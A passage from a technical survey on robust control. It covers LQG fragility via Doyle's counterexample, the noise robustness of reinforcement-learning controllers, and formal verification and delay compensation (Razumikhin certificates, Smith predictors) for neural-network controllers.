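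Combining this filter with the linear quadratic regulator gives the *linear quadratic Gaussian* (LQG) controller, $u=-K\hat x$. If the plant is linear and the noise is Gaussian, no controller has a lower average quadratic cost. The designer can calculate $K$ as if there were no noise and $L$ as if there were no control.

The regulator alone has good margins. When it measures the whole state exactly, its loop stays stable if the plant's gain halves or grows without limit, or if the phase shifts by up to 60 degrees. In *Guaranteed margins for LQG regulators*, Doyle (1978) showed by counterexample that LQG has no guaranteed margins.

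### Doyle's counterexample

Doyle's plant has two states, and the sensor measures only the first:

$$\dot x_1 = x_1+x_2+w,\qquad \dot x_2 = x_2+mu+w,\qquad y=x_1+v.$$

Here $w$ is a random disturbance that pushes both states equally, $v$ is sensor noise of intensity 1, and $m$ is the true strength of the actuator, which the designer assumes to be 1. The cost is $q(x_1+x_2)^2+u^2$, averaged over time. If $\sigma$ is the intensity of $w$, the optimal design is

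$$u=-f(\hat x_1+\hat x_2),\quad f=2+\sqrt{4+q},\qquad L=\begin{bmatrix}d\\ d\end{bmatrix},\quad d=2+\sqrt{4+\sigma}.$$

The plant and filter together have a fourth-order characteristic equation, and stability requires all its coefficients to be positive. Only the last two depend on $m$, which gives the conditions

$$d+f-4+2(m-1)df>0,\qquad 1+(1-m)df>0.$$

Choosing $q=\sigma=60$ makes both gains equal to 10. The conditions become $16+200(m-1)>0$ and $1+100(1-m)>0$, so $m$ must lie between 0.92 and 1.01. Positive coefficients alone don't guarantee stability for a fourth-order equation, and the full Routh-Hurwitz test raises the lower limit to 0.93. An actuator just over 1% stronger than assumed therefore makes the loop unstable, even though the controller is optimal for the assumed plant.

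The upper limit on $m$ comes from how the loop responds to constant signals. The plant turns a constant command $u$ into a measurement of $mu$, and the controller turns a constant measurement $y$ into a command of $\frac{100}{101}y$. At $m=1.01$ the two factors multiply to 1, so a constant deviation persists, and at larger $m$ it grows.

No choice of weights makes the design robust. Even the smallest possible gains, close to 4, put the upper limit at 1.0625, and increasing $q$ or $\sigma$ brings it closer to 1. With $f=d=100$, an error of 0.01% is enough to destabilize the loop.

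An engineer who tested only for delay would miss this weakness and prefer the fragile controller. With both gains at 10, the loop has a delay margin of 0.30 seconds, compared with 0.14 seconds for the same regulator acting on exact measurements of both states.

Doyle suggested designing the filter for fictitious noise instead of the real disturbance. Doyle and Stein later developed this idea into *loop transfer recovery*. Suppose the designer pretends that a very strong disturbance enters only where the command does:

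| Controller, with $f=10$ | Filter gains | Stable range of $m$ |
|---|---|---|
| Measures both states exactly | none | above 0.2 |
| LQG for the real disturbance, $\sigma=60$ | 10 and 10 | 0.93 to 1.01 |
| Filter for fictitious noise of intensity $10^6$ | 47 and 1,046 | 0.27 to 3.1 |

The third controller tolerates large errors in the model's value for the actuator's strength, but in exchange it passes the fastest sensor noise to the actuator about 55 times as strongly as the second controller does.

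### Does a policy trained on noisy measurements have the same weakness?

In *Recovering Robustness in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Venkataraman and Seiler (2018) trained a controller on Doyle's plant. They simulated the plant in steps of 0.1 seconds, with cost weights and disturbances of 1,000, and used the negative of the LQG cost as the reward. The controller was linear, with two internal states and four adjustable parameters, and it received only the noisy measurement. They trained it by running 100 steps of gradient ascent from each of 30,000 random starting points.

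| Controller | Average cost | Stable range of the plant's gain | Phase margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| LQG | 137,300 | 0.9802 to 1.0007 | 0.07° |
| Trained policy | 148,800 | 0.9633 to 1.0109 | 0.33° |

The policy was slightly less fragile than LQG, apparently because it had not quite reached the optimum, but it would still fail if the plant's gain rose by 1.1%. The fragility thus comes from the objective, which rewards performance on one exact plant, and better training makes a policy more fragile.

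The result is limited evidence about practical reinforcement learning. Venkataraman and Seiler calculated the rewards and gradients exactly instead of estimating them from simulated runs, and their four-parameter linear policy is far simpler than a neural network. But they also found small margins on a second plant, a simplified flexible aircraft, where the policy had too few internal states to copy the LQG controller. Over 25 training runs, the gain and phase variation the policy could tolerate ranged from almost as little as the LQG controller could to considerably more.

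Imitation may transfer the weakness more directly. *Generalizable Output Feedback Optimal Control via Transformers Without Explicit State Estimation* (2026) trains one network to reproduce the commands of LQG controllers for many plants from a short window of noisy measurements. If an LQG controller has small stability margins, a network that copies it closely should have similarly small margins.

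On Doyle's plant, stronger random disturbances during training make a policy less robust, because a larger $\sigma$ in the formula raises $d$ and narrows the stable range. These disturbances push on the system from outside the loop and don't reproduce the change to the loop itself that a wrong actuator strength causes.

During training, Venkataraman and Seiler therefore multiplied each command by a random factor up to 40% above or below 1. Larger variation increased both the margins and the average cost. This is domain randomization applied to the relevant error, a wrong input gain, and it doesn't require equations for the plant.

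### Adding sensor noise during training

Training with sensor noise has a different effect, because it lowers the policy's gain. Suppose an error follows $x_{t+1}=x_t+u_t$, and the policy acts on a noisy measurement, $u_t=-K(x_t+n_t)$. If typical errors have size $X$ and the noise has size $N$, the gain that gives the smallest squared error after one step is

$$K=\frac{X^2}{X^2+N^2}.$$

The best gain is 1 without noise, 0.8 when the noise is half the size of the errors, and 0.5 when the two are equal in size. The gain of a policy trained at one noise level is therefore too high for a noisier sensor and too low for a cleaner one.

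Sabaa and Emam (2026), in *Energy-Aware Path Following*, trained a PPO policy to steer a simulated electric car. Once the policy could follow a curve, they continued training with added noise, which had a standard deviation of 0.02 on the scale of the network's inputs. To measure how well the trained policy handled different amounts of noise, they tested it at five noise levels, with five random noise sequences at each.

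| Noise in the inputs | Equivalent in position / heading | Tracking error |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | none | 0.31 m |
| 0.01 | 5 cm / 1.8° | 0.31 m |
| 0.02 (as in training) | 10 cm / 3.6° | 0.37 m |
| 0.05 | 25 cm / 9° | 1.55 m |
| 0.10 | 50 cm / 18° | 2.02 m |

Sabaa and Emam conclude that the policy degrades sharply only at noise levels beyond those of typical sensors. That seems right for heading, where they quote errors of 1 to 3 degrees. But they put the error of satellite positioning in production cars at 10 to 20 centimetres, a range that starts at the training level and ends close to the level where the tracking error had already quadrupled. They tested only the learned policy with noise, although the study also includes a model predictive controller and two classical ones.

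Noise in training can also stop a policy from learning at all. *Benchmarking Robustness of Reinforcement Learning Approaches using safe-control-gym* (Glossop, 2022) tested four learned controllers on a cart-pole in safe-control-gym, a set of simulated robots with adjustable disturbances. One controller used PPO, one used SAC, and the other two trained against an adversary that tried to push the pole over. Each score is the average of 25 runs of up to 250 steps.

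All four controllers coped with random measurement noise, and PPO scored highest. Glossop's illustrations use a standard deviation of 0.15, which is 15 centimetres for the cart's position and 8.6 degrees for the pole's angle. Training against an adversary gave no clear advantage. Measurement errors that rose and fell in a regular wave did much more harm, and every controller's score quickly fell to zero as the wave grew. An error lasting two steps had no effect, even when very large. These results fit how filters behave, since a plant averages out fast errors but has time to follow slow ones.

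Glossop then trained PPO and one of the adversarial methods with measurement noise for a million steps. Any such noise during training reduced their scores to almost zero. Unlike in the driving study, Glossop added the noise from the start, before the policy could balance the pole. Glossop suggests training without disturbances first, but did not test this.

These scores can be misleading. Glossop divided each run's total by the number of steps it lasted, and found that SAC sometimes scored higher because it failed sooner. The tests also included no model-based controller, although safe-control-gym provides several. Glossop's main recommendation is to add a state estimator, which LQG already has in its Kalman filter.

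### Smoothness penalties and bounded networks

Designers can also limit a policy's gain directly. *Revisiting Temporal Regularization for Smooth Control in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Ahn, Lee and colleagues, 2026) splits the command's rate of change into a part caused by real changes in the state and a part caused by noise. The noise part is at most the policy's steepest slope, which is the neural network's counterpart of the gain $K$, times the rate at which the noise changes.

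CAPS, a widely used training penalty, reduces the slope by penalizing differences between consecutive commands, and between the commands for a state and for randomly chosen states near it. Ahn and colleagues' method, CATS, keeps only the first part and steadily increases its weight. They argue that when two states can both lead to the same next state, the penalty pulls their commands toward that state's command, and so toward each other. They prove that the average squared difference between the two commands is at most twice the penalty. The proof covers only states that share a next state, so the effect on noise in general still needs testing.

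Policies for simulated hopping and walking robots were trained without noise, and random errors of up to half of each measurement's usual standard deviation were then added. The comparison included LipsNet++, which penalizes how steeply the controller's output changes with its measurements, and ASAP, from *Enhancing Control Policy Smoothness by Aligning Actions with Predictions from Preceding States* (2026). Each result is an average over ten training runs.

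| Method | Hopper, SAC: no noise → most noise | Walker, PPO: no noise → most noise | Walker, SAC: no noise → most noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 2,656 → 1,114 | 3,510 → 1,652 | 4,189 → 2,902 |
| CAPS | 2,856 → 1,063 | 3,626 → 2,398 | 4,651 → 3,082 |
| ASAP | 3,014 → 1,427 | 3,754 → 2,079 | 4,466 → 2,987 |
| LipsNet++ | 2,570 → 1,384 | 2,344 → 2,109 | 4,419 → 3,692 |
| CATS | 3,046 → 1,846 | 4,071 → 2,427 | 4,714 → 3,583 |

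Smoothing helped in most cases, and CATS helped without lowering the score in clean conditions. CATS still lost between 24% and 40% of its score at the highest noise level. LipsNet++ lost only 10% on the PPO walker, but its score in clean conditions was a third lower than that of the policy without a penalty. On the walkers, the differences between the best methods are well within the uncertainty of the averages.

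Strong smoothing can remove commands the task needs. In *Beyond Action Residuals* (2026), a stronger CAPS penalty made a robot arm's motion less jerky but cut its success rate from 96% to 73%. In *ZAPS-DA* (2026), smoothing a simulated car's throttle weakened its emergency braking and led to more crashes. In *Athena-WBC* (2026), a humanoid robot likewise tracked better without the smoothness terms in its reward, but its commands changed 2.7 times as fast. Adding CAPS undid only about two thirds of that increase.

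A penalty only discourages steep slopes. A *Lipschitz-bounded* network rules them out by its construction, so that for any two observations $o_1$ and $o_2$,

$$\|\pi(o_1)-\pi(o_2)\|\le\gamma\,\|o_1-o_2\|.$$

If a policy's Lipschitz constant is at most $\gamma$, a measurement error of size $n$ can change the command by at most $\gamma n$. On a simulated pendulum, *On Robust Reinforcement Learning with Lipschitz-Bounded Policy Networks* (2024) found that a smaller $\gamma$ made policies more robust to delays and to deliberately chosen measurement errors. This is consistent with the effect of a lower gain in a linear loop. Performance suffered when $\gamma$ was too small, because the best way to swing up a pendulum involves abrupt reversals of torque.

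If the plant is unstable, $\gamma$ must also exceed the minimum gain needed to stabilize it. For $\dot X=X+U$, that minimum is 1 if the policy acts only on the current $X$.

### A direct comparison under noise

*Model Free Deep Deterministic Policy Gradient Controller for Setpoint Tracking of Non-minimum Phase Systems* (Tavakkoli, Sarhadi and colleagues, 2024) compares LQI with two controllers trained with DDPG, on a plant that first moves in the wrong direction after each command. One learned three feedback gains, the same structure as LQI, and the other was a neural network. All three designs used the same quadratic cost. During the test, the researchers added a disturbance of 0.2 after 15 seconds and noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 after 20 seconds, neither of which was present when the learned controllers were trained.

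| Controller | Squared error, clean → perturbed | Command movement, clean → perturbed | Delay margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| LQI | 19.4 → 21.2 | 40.4 → 72.7 | 0.85 s |
| DDPG, three gains | 20.9 → 22.3 | 82.7 → 237.6 | 0.08 s |
| DDPG, neural network | 12.8 → 14.1 | 26.9 → 62.8 | 0.55 s |

The network had the smallest error and moved the actuator least, both with and without the perturbations. Its command movement rose by a factor of 2.3, compared with 1.8 for LQI, but the absolute increases were similar, at 36 and 32. Command movement rose much more with the learned gains, by 155.

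The two DDPG controllers thus differ from each other far more than the network differs from LQI. The three-gain controller could have matched LQI exactly, but its training settled on worse gains, which gave twice the overshoot and a tenth of the delay margin. It did poorly because it was badly tuned, not because it was learned. The network's lead is also weak evidence for learning, since it comes from one plant and one noise level. In the later four-plant study, noise and a disturbance increased rudder movement far more under PPO than under LQI.

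Tavakkoli and colleagues compared two kinds of controller that both lacked the usual protection against noise. LQI acted directly on the plant's states, without a Kalman filter, and the policies had no memory to average successive measurements. A more useful test would give LQI an estimator and the network a recurrent memory, train the network at the expected noise level, and vary the actuator's strength by a few percent to check for the weakness Doyle found.

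## What can be proved about a trained neural-network controller?

A high average score in simulation doesn't prove that a policy is stable. If a policy fails from one starting state in 10,000 and scores perfectly from the rest, its average is only 0.01% below the maximum, far less than the usual difference between two training runs.

The critic trained in DDPG resembles a Lyapunov function. It estimates the remaining cost, and for the linear quadratic regulator the smallest achievable remaining cost is a Lyapunov function. But the critic's estimate is approximate, and training usually multiplies later costs by a discount factor $\gamma$ per step. If $J(s)$ is the discounted cost from state $s$, $c(s)$ the cost of the current step and $s'$ the next state, then $J(s) = c(s) + \gamma J(s')$, so $J$ falls only when $c(s) > (1-\gamma)J(s)$. With $\gamma = 0.99$, a deviation whose cost grows by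 0.5% per step forever still has a finite discounted cost.

A stability proof therefore has to come from a separate check, either after training or as part of it.

### Checking a Lyapunov function over a whole region

Li, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN*, explain how to do this with a *verifier*, a program that computes guaranteed bounds on the output of a neural network. The designer trains a policy together with a candidate Lyapunov function $V$, which may be a second network. The designer also picks a box $\mathcal B$ of states around the target, a level $\rho$ and a rate $\kappa$. If $x^+$ is the state one time step after $x$, the verifier tries to prove that every $x$ in the box satisfies

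$$V(x) \ge \rho \quad\text{or}\quad \big[\,V(x^+) \le (1-\kappa)V(x)\ \text{ and }\ x^+ \in \mathcal B\,\big].$$

If the plant starts in the box with $V$ below $\rho$, its next state is also in the box, and $V$ is smaller by at least the fraction $\kappa$. The same then holds at every later step, so the verifier only has to check single steps. All such starting states belong to the *region of attraction*, the set of states from which the plant returns to its target.

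A box contains infinitely many states, so the verifier works with bounds. Take the plant $x^+ = x + u$ and the small network

$$u = -0.6\,\text{relu}(x) + 0.6\,\text{relu}(-x),$$

where $\text{relu}(z)$ equals $z$ for positive $z$ and zero otherwise. This is just $u=-0.6x$, so $x^+ = 0.4x$, but a general-purpose verifier has to work that out from the network's parts.

For $x$ between −1 and 1, both relu terms lie between 0 and 1. Treating them as independent gives a next state of up to 1.6, which would allow the deviation to grow. Linear bounds are tighter because they keep the dependence on $x$. On this interval, $\text{relu}(x) \ge x$ and $\text{relu}(-x) \le (1-x)/2$, which together give $x^+ \le 0.1x + 0.3$. The maximum of this bound is 0.4, which is exact. At $x=0$, however, the bound still allows a next state of 0.3, so it doesn't prove that small deviations shrink. The verifier then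 splits the interval at zero. In each half, one neuron is always on and the other always off, so the bounds become exact and $V = x^2$ passes the test.

For larger networks, the verifier first follows the gradient of the condition to search for a state that violates it. It then carries linear bounds backward through the layers and splits only those boxes where the result is inconclusive. A graphics processor can handle tens of thousands of boxes at once. The result is "verified", "falsified" or, if time runs out, "unknown", which leaves open whether the loop is stable. Near the target, both sides of the inequality approach zero, which makes the check sensitive to numerical error. For plants in continuous time, Li and colleagues exclude a small neighbourhood of the target, so the certificate shows that the plant reaches this neighbourhood and stays there.

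Li and colleagues also cover bounded disturbances. If a disturbance can add at most $\nu$ to $V$ in one step, the state stays in the region as long as $\nu \le \kappa\rho$. The disturbance may enter the plant's equations anywhere, so the same check could cover a bounded measurement error or a wrong value for the mass. The guarantee doesn't cover Gaussian sensor noise, because that noise has no upper bound.

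### How large a system can a verifier handle?

The number of boxes can grow exponentially with the number of state variables, and the verified systems are still small. *Lyapunov-stable Neural Control for State and Output Feedback* (2024) extended the approach from policies that use measurements of the full state to *output feedback*, where an observer estimates the state from sensor readings. The proof must then also cover the estimation errors, which adds variables to split.

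Earlier methods looked for states that violated the condition, trained on them and repeated the search. This removes individual violations, but the verifier's bounds may remain loose, which makes the final proof slow. In *Certified Training with Branch-and-Bound for Lyapunov-stable Neural Control*, Shi, Li and colleagues (2024) train on the bounds themselves and split difficult boxes during training. Their largest system is a drone that moves in a vertical plane. With the full state measured, verification took 49 seconds instead of 1.1 hours, and the region of attraction was 16 times as large. With output feedback, verification took 0.8 hours instead of 8.9, and the region was 164 times as large. The method assumes the designer knows the drone's equations.

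The networks are also simple. *The Fifth International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2024)* (2024) used earlier versions of these drone controllers as test problems, and describes the controller and observer as shallow networks and the Lyapunov function as quadratic. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (2026) still includes the planar drone, but replaces its equations with a shallow network trained to imitate it, so the verifier doesn't have to handle sines and cosines. A proof that uses this network applies to the original equations only if the designer also bounds the difference between the two.

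Satisfiability solvers can also certify neural controllers for small plants. *Learning neural controllers for nonlinear systems from data* (2026) used the solver dReal to certify a neural controller that levitates an iron ball, a plant with three states. In simulations, the Lyapunov function also decreased well outside the certified region, so the certificate was conservative.

None of these examples includes a delay. In principle, a designer could handle a known delay by verifying the controller on the augmented state, but the computation required would grow quickly. With a delay of 1.5 seconds and time steps of 0.1 seconds, the one-state plant has 16 variables, and halving the box once along each variable gives 65,536 smaller boxes. On Mo and colleagues' freeway, 40 commands in transit to each of 200 grid points would add 8,000 variables.

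### Replacing the network with inequalities

Yin, Seiler and Arcak's method avoids splitting the state space by bounding each neuron's output between two straight lines. Consider the plant $x^+ = 1.1x + u$ with the one-neuron policy $u = -2\tanh(x)$. For deviations below 20, the curve $2\tanh(x)$ lies between the lines $0.1x$ and $2x$. Any policy between these lines puts the next state between $-0.9x$ and $x$, so the deviation shrinks. The proof doesn't use the exact shape of the curve. In this example the limit of 20 is still exact, because the command cannot exceed 2 and the plant's own growth at $x=20$ is 2 per step.

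For a neuron with input $z$ and output $\omega$, lying between lines of slope $\alpha$ and $\beta$, the same fact reads

$$(\omega-\alpha z)(\beta z-\omega) \ge 0.$$

This is a *quadratic constraint*. With several neurons and states, the designer looks for a quadratic Lyapunov function $V=x^TPx$ and non-negative weights $\lambda_i$ such that

$$V(x^+) - V(x) + \sum_i \lambda_i(\omega_i-\alpha_i z_i)(\beta_i z_i-\omega_i) < 0$$

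for every nonzero combination of states and neuron outputs, including combinations the network could never produce. For the actual network, the sum is never negative, so $V$ has to fall. If the plant is linear, a standard optimization program can search for $P$ and the weights.

This method can include delays and parameter errors, because similar inequalities describe them. However, the proof must hold for every network that satisfies the inequalities, so it may fail for a stable loop because another such network would make the loop unstable. The optimization problem also grows with the number of neurons and the length of the delay.

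Montazeri and Siami (2025), in *Delay-Independent Safe Control with Neural Networks*, adapted the method to a plant with three states, uncertain parameters and a delay. With a delay of 0.07 seconds and time steps of 0.01 seconds, the method produced a certificate in 2.2 seconds. With a delay of 0.7 seconds and steps of 0.1 seconds, it found none. This failure is weak evidence against quadratic constraints, because the program that found the first certificate must have used a different inequality from the one printed in the paper. The delay term in the printed inequality has a positive sign, which would make the condition impossible to satisfy for any plant. A negative sign is equally valid, because the term describes an exact equality.

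### Certificates that hold for every delay

Backstepping adds the commands in transit to the Lyapunov function $V$, whereas *Razumikhin's method* keeps $V$ as a function of the current state and requires it to decrease only when it is close to or above its highest value during the last delay period. $V$ therefore cannot rise above its recent maximum, and a small margin in the condition makes that maximum shrink to zero over time.

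Wafi applies this to a linear plant with a fixed neural policy. In the case of one state, the loop is

$$\dot x(t) = -ax(t) + b\,\pi\big(x(t-\tau)\big),$$

where the policy $\pi$ outputs zero at the target and has a slope of at most $L$. When $x^2$ is close to its recent peak, the delayed state can be only slightly larger than the current one. The delayed command then pushes the state away at a rate of at most about $bL|x|$, while the plant pulls it back at the rate $a|x|$. So $V$ falls if $bL < a$. The delay $\tau$ doesn't appear in this condition, so it guarantees stability for every constant delay. With more states, the condition becomes a matrix inequality.

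For the valve-controlled flow, $a = 1/156.46$ and $b = 3.8163/156.46$, which gives $L < 0.262$. This is the same limit as for proportional control, so a policy that passes the test can at best roughly halve the plant's time constant.

The condition also requires the plant to be stable on its own, since $a$ has to be positive. Wafi did not check whether the trained policy meets the condition. The policy would fail anyway, because one of its inputs is the accumulated error, which doesn't decay by itself. The sticking valve also violates the assumption of a linear plant.

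Montazeri and Siami's own certificate can cover some unstable plants. It applies to *positive systems*, whose states never become negative if they start at or above zero, as with liquid levels or concentrations. Their plant obeys

$$\dot x(t) = A_0x(t) + A_1x(t-\tau) + B\,\Phi\big(Cx(t-\tau)\big),$$

where $\Phi$ is the network. They first calculate two slopes, $\gamma_1$ and $\gamma_2$, that enclose the network's output over a range of non-negative measurements. The main conditions are that $A_1+B\gamma_1C$ has no negative entries, and that $A_0+A_1+B\gamma_2C$ describes a stable plant without delay. The delayed terms then never push a state below zero, so a late correction cannot start an oscillation around it. Checking both conditions took about 50 microseconds.

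In their example, the plant is unstable without control, and the network, trained to imitate a PID controller, stabilizes it for any delay. This is possible because the growth comes from a term equal to 3 times the sum of the states $\tau$ seconds ago, and the network subtracts between 2.44 and 3 times that same delayed sum. The correction therefore always arrives together with the growth it has to cancel. In the plant $\dot X = X + U(t-D)$, by contrast, growth depends on the current state, and any command that pushes a positive $X$ toward zero violates the first condition.

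In *Neural Vector Lyapunov-Razumikhin Certificates for Delayed Interconnected Systems*, Zhou, Wang and Yang (2026) describe Montazeri and Siami's result as the only notable earlier attempt to guarantee the stability of neural controllers under delay. Zhou and colleagues consider groups of vehicles, drones or power inverters that react to delayed messages from their neighbours. Each member has its own Lyapunov function. When no relevant recent value of these functions is much higher than a member's own, that member's next value may not exceed a weighted sum of its own and its neighbours' current values, plus an allowance for disturbances. The weights add up to less than one, which keeps deviations from growing as they pass through the group.

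Zhou and colleagues check the condition on a grid of recent states, with a safety margin for the gaps between grid points. They include only histories that the group can reach and check one member of each type. Verification took between 6 and 33 minutes for groups of 6 to 50 members. Without these shortcuts, it exceeded the five-hour limit. Verification took about as long for delays of five steps as for delays of one, which is surprising because each step of delay adds dimensions to the grid, and the number of grid points should grow exponentially.

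The certified policies did not lose accuracy. In the vehicle platoon, under the smaller of two disturbances, the certified policy's tracking error was 0.81, compared with 1.05 for the original policy and 1.04 when a model-based predictor compensated for the delay. In the drone formation, all the methods were within about 1% of each other. But Zhou and colleagues assume that each member's own sensors and actuators respond without delay, so their proof does not cover delayed commands. None of these three certificates applies to $\dot X = X+U(t-D)$, which predictor feedback stabilizes for any known delay.

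### Linear policies that learn with a proof

Much more can be proved if the policy and the plant are linear. For a plant $s_{t+1}=As_t+Ba_t$ with the policy $a_t=Ks_t$, Vernade and colleagues reduce the stability check to finding a positive definite matrix $P$ for which

$$(A+BK)^TP(A+BK)-P$$

is negative definite. A computer can do this almost instantly, whatever method produced $K$.

Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Reinforcement Learning-Based Optimal Control for Multiplicative-Noise Systems with Input Delay*, also prove that the learning process converges. Their plant has an input delay of $d$ steps and parameters that vary at random:

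$$x_{k+1} = (A+w_k\bar A)\,x_k + (B+w_k\bar B)\,u_{k-d}.$$

Here $w_k$ is a new random number at every step, with mean 0 and variance 1. Engineers call this kind of variation *multiplicative noise*. The optimal controller multiplies a gain $K$ by the expected state at the moment the command arrives, so it is a form of predictor feedback.

The algorithm starts with a gain that stabilizes the plant. It runs the plant with this gain, adds random exploration to the commands, and fits the remaining cost to the recorded data by least squares. It then uses this cost to calculate a better gain and repeats the process. Wang and colleagues prove that every gain in the sequence stabilizes the plant, meaning that the average squared state goes to zero. They also prove that the cost never rises from one gain to the next and that the gains converge to the optimum.

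Their method also needs less data than learning on the augmented state. For a plant with two states, one actuator and a delay of 40 steps, it has to estimate 126 numbers, compared with 946 for the augmented state.

These results depend on strong assumptions. The designer must know $A$, $B$ and the delay, because the controller uses them to predict the state. Only $\bar A$ and $\bar B$, which describe the random variation, may be unknown. The proof also uses exact averages, whereas the algorithm estimates them from a limited number of runs. In the paper's example, with two states and a delay of two steps, 400 runs gave a gain about 1% from the optimum.

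The algorithm needs a stabilizing gain at the start. In that example it can start from zero because the plant is stable without control. For an unstable plant, the designer could start with an ordinary predictor for the average plant, which should be stabilizing if the random variation is small. Learning would then improve a controller that the designer has already derived.

### What testing alone can show

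Testing requires no assumptions about the form of the plant or the policy. If a controller fails in a fraction $p$ of runs, the chance of seeing no failures in $n$ independent runs is $(1-p)^n$. When no failures are seen, setting this chance to 5% gives a 95% upper confidence bound on the failure rate of about $3/n$, or 0.3% for a thousand runs.

For failures that occur at a constant rate $r$ per hour, the chance of no failure in $T$ hours is $e^{-rT}$, and the same reasoning gives $T \approx 3/r$. Showing that a controller fails at most once in a billion hours would take three billion hours without failure. Running day and night, a single machine would need about 340,000 years and a fleet of 10,000 would need 34 years. If one failure occurred during the test, the total would rise to 4.7 billion hours.

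Simulation can supply that many hours. Ten thousand simulators, each running a thousand times faster than real time, would finish in under two weeks. But the result would put an upper limit on the failure rate in the simulator, and would be weak evidence about a plant with a delay or fault that the simulator lacks. Even in a perfect simulator, test conditions must occur as often as they do in use. If a dangerous condition is ten times as common on the road as in the tests, the real failure rate could be ten times the calculated limit.

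The calculation also assumes that the designer chose the controller before the tests. Suppose a designer trains 100 policies that all fail in 1% of runs, and tests each of them 300 times. About five will pass every test by luck. If the designer picks one of those five and applies the formula, the limit comes out at 1%, but the claimed 95% confidence no longer holds. A retrained network is a different controller, so its test hours start again from zero.

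Random tests are bad at finding small pockets of states where the controller fails. With six state variables, a pocket that covers 1% of the range of each variable takes up one part in $10^{12}$ of the box's volume, so a thousand random starting states would almost certainly miss it. A verifier's gradient search has a better chance of finding it. If the verifier completes its proof, the region it checked contains no such pocket.

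### The guarantees compared

| Method | What it establishes | What it assumes | What voids it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Backstepping with a predictor | Exponential stability for any known delay, including for unstable plants | Correct equations and delay, full state measured, a strong enough actuator | An error beyond the margin (0.116 s of delay in the one-state example), or a saturated actuator |
| Verified Lyapunov function (Shi and colleagues) | Return to the target from every state in a calculated region | Known equations, no delay | A start outside the region, an unmodelled delay, or a model error that the check did not include |
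| Quadratic constraints (Yin, Seiler and Arcak) | Stability near the target for a whole set of plants | A linear plant with errors inside stated bounds | Larger errors, or a deviation that takes a neuron outside its assumed range |
| Razumikhin condition (Wafi) | Stability for every constant delay | A linear plant that is stable on its own, and a gentle policy | A steeper policy, an accumulated error among the inputs, or a sticking valve |
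| Positive-system test (Montazeri and Siami) | Stability for every constant delay, from non-negative states | Delayed terms that never push a state below zero | A negative state, or a correction that arrives later than the growth it should cancel |
| Razumikhin certificates for groups (Zhou and colleagues) | Bounded deviations in groups of up to 50 members | Bounded message delays and disturbances | A delay in a member's own sensors or actuators |
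| Linear learning (Wang and colleagues) | Stability at every update and convergence to the optimal gain | Known average plant and delay, and a stabilizing gain to start from | A wrong model or delay, or too little data |
| Testing | An upper limit on the failure rate, at a stated confidence level | Independent runs under the conditions of use | New conditions, retraining, or choosing the controller by its test results |

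## Can delay compensation from a model be combined with a learned controller?

A designer can use a model to compensate for the delay and train the policy as if there were none. This avoids the long list of past commands in an augmented state and the trouble Siraskar had training a valve policy with delay in the simulator. Keeping a stability proof is harder, because the proof usually comes from the model-based part and holds only while the network's errors stay within limits that training does not enforce.

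### The Smith predictor

The oldest delay compensator, which Otto Smith published in 1957, works with controllers designed for the plant without delay. The control computer runs two copies of the plant's model and feeds both with the commands it sends to the real plant. One copy includes the delay, and its output is $y_n$. The other leaves the delay out, and its output is $y_0$. Instead of the measurement $y$, the controller receives

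$$y_f = y - y_n + y_0.$$

If the model is exact, the measurement and the delayed copy cancel, so the controller receives only $y_0$ and issues the commands that suit a plant without delay. The real plant receives those commands $\ell$ seconds later and goes through the same motion with the same delay.

In transfer functions, let $G$ be the plant without delay, $K$ the controller, $R$ the target and $T=e^{-\ell s}$ the delay. Wafi gives the response to the target as

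$$\frac{Y}{R} = \frac{KG}{1+KG}\,T.$$

The denominator determines whether the loop is stable, and the delay no longer appears in it. But the factor $T$ remains, so the output still starts to move $\ell$ seconds late.

Without a predictor, the valve-controlled flow process with a proportional gain of 5 becomes unstable at a delay of 13 seconds. With an exact predictor and a delay of 50 seconds, the flow does not respond for 50 seconds after a change of target, then approaches its new value with the usual time constant of 7.8 seconds. If a disturbance suddenly lowers the flow, $y_f$ drops with it and the controller responds at once, but the correction also takes 50 seconds to reach the flow.

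Predictor feedback starts each prediction from the measured state, whereas the Smith predictor never resets its copies of the plant model to match the plant. Not resetting them is harmless for a stable plant, because an initial mismatch dies out by itself.

### A policy trained without delay

Wafi trained a DDPG policy on the flow process without delay, then fixed its weights. The policy had the same inputs as Siraskar's and a similar reward. The test simulations included a sticking valve and delays from 5 to 300 seconds. A PID controller and a linear quadratic regulator ran under the same conditions. (The simulations come from an earlier conference study that Wafi wrote with Siami and Sznaier.)

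Without the predictor, the policy worked at delays below about 20 seconds and did worse at longer ones. For comparison, a proportional controller with a gain of 3.4 has a delay margin of 20 seconds on this process if the valve doesn't stick. The two classical controllers also got worse as the delay grew, and their responses diverged at a delay of 300 seconds.

Wafi made an unstable version of the process by reversing the sign of the plant's pole, so that deviations grow by a factor of 2.7 every 156 seconds. The policy had never trained on this plant, and it already tracked poorly at a delay of 10 seconds without the predictor. Adding the predictor let it track its target in the cases shown, with similar results at every delay.

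The 20-second limit comes from the stable plant and the plotted successes come from the unstable one, so the two results are not a direct before-and-after comparison. Wafi plots curves but gives no tracking errors, and does not state whether the predictor had the correct delay in every run. The classical controllers could also use the predictor. The experiment is therefore evidence that delay compensation helps, but not that a learned policy makes better use of it.

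### How wrong can the predictor's delay be?

If the predictor's delay is off by $\Delta$ seconds, $y$ and $y_n$ no longer cancel, and their difference goes back into the loop. For a linear controller, each trip around the loop multiplies this extra signal by

$$\Phi_0\,(T_p - T_n), \qquad \Phi_0 = \frac{KG}{1+KG},$$

where $T_p$ is the plant's delay and $T_n$ the predictor's. The factor $\Phi_0$ is the response of the delay-free loop to its target. As in the earlier calculations, $T_p - T_n$ has the size $2|\sin(\omega\Delta/2)|$, which is at most $\omega|\Delta|$.

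The *small-gain theorem* says that a loop made of stable parts is stable if every ripple returns smaller than it started. That gives Wafi's bound,

$$|\Delta|\cdot\|s\Phi_0\|_\infty < 1,$$

where the double bars stand for the largest size over all frequencies. For the flow process under proportional control,

$$s\Phi_0 = \frac{3.8163K\,s}{156.46\,s + 1 + 3.8163K}.$$

The size of this expression rises with frequency toward $3.8163K/156.46$, so the permitted error is $41/K$ seconds. Replacing the sine by its upper bound somewhat understates the tolerance, and the last column of the table gives the value with the sine kept.

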